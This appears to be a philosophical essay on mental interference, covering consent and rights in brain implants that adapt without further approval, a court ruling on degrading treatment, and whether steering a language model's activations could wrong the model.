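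The stranger would be terrified to learn about the injection, but we can suppose that he never does. A defender of effects might then accept that this injection did no harm and was not wrong in itself. Injecting sleeping strangers nearly always does harm, which justifies a strict rule against it regardless of what is in the syringe, but many people will still think that the intruder wronged this particular stranger. The defender's alternative, as with the juror and the tap on the head, is to count the way something came about as one of its effects.

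The European Court of Human Rights has looked beyond physical effects in deciding what counts as degrading. In a British case, it held that corporal punishment by the police was an assault on the applicant's dignity, even though it caused no severe or lasting physical effects, because it treated him as "an object in the power of the authorities". Ligthart and colleagues think a similar objection could apply to a state that tried to change offenders purely by altering their brains. They think the objection would be weaker if the state combined the treatment with education, work training or therapy that engaged with the offender as a person.

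Suppose the course and the drug would leave Callum equally peaceful, healthy and able to explain why fighting is wrong. Someone who cares only about effects can tell the court to choose the cheaper one. Other people will want to know whether Callum agreed, and whether he had a chance to reject what the court wanted him to believe.

### Implants that adjust themselves

Consent and rights are harder to apply when no person chooses the particular intervention. *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference* describes an imaginary "patient X", who agrees to an implant that learns from her brain activity and adjusts its stimulation to prevent depression. Her doctor explains that it should act on her serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants did. Months later, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her brain's reward circuits instead. She avoids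 the depression but becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

Although Patient X knew that the implant would adapt, Tesink and colleagues argue that agreeing to an adaptive device doesn't mean agreeing to every intervention it produces. They compare the implant to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and, while operating, decides to perform another procedure nearby. The surgeon should have asked first. But making the implant wait for a doctor's approval could defeat its purpose, because an acute episode may need a quick response.

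It is also unclear who, if anyone, has infringed patient X's rights. The designer had little control over what the implant learned, and the doctor may have found out about the new stimulation only after it began. Tesink and colleagues suggest that the implant itself could have infringed her rights if it is a moral agent. They assume that a system can have a minimal kind of moral agency by acting autonomously, interactively and adaptively, even if it isn't conscious and can't deserve blame. Many philosophers require more for moral agency. If they are right, the implant can't infringe her rights, just as a flash of lightning that triggers a seizure can't. The doctor might still be responsible for negligence.

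Even if the implant is a moral agent, it may not be separate from patient X. Tesink and colleagues consider three possibilities. If she and the implant are two agents, it can infringe her rights as another person could. If it has become part of her own agency, its effects are more like an unwanted memory coming to mind than an infringement, because people usually hold rights only against others. If they form a "hybrid" agent, sometimes acting together and sometimes separately, whether the implant infringed her rights depends on which they were doing at the time, and this may be very hard to establish.

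If patient X and the implant can be one agent, then the more deeply an implant shapes the desires and intentions behind a person's actions, the easier it is to argue that the implant is part of her and so can't infringe her rights. But a manufacturer shouldn't be able to escape complaints by making its device more pervasive. One answer is to require more than causal involvement before a device counts as part of someone's agency. For example, it might also have to serve aims she would endorse. The implant that made patient X impulsive would probably fail this test.

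### Prompting, training and steering a model

Patient X's case raises the question of whether a machine can wrong a person. When we ask whether steering a language model is worse than prompting it, the question may instead be whether a person can wrong a machine. Steering can wrong the model only if the model has interests someone could harm or autonomy someone could fail to respect. If it has neither, steering wrongs it no more than retuning wrongs a piano, even if no prompt could have produced the same activations.

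The methods could still differ in their effects on people. A company that retrains a model can change the answers millions of users receive, while a user's prompt normally affects only one conversation. If a model did have interests, we would have to explain why the method mattered to it. Consent would be an awkward explanation, because a model can't agree to its initial training before that training has given it any preferences.
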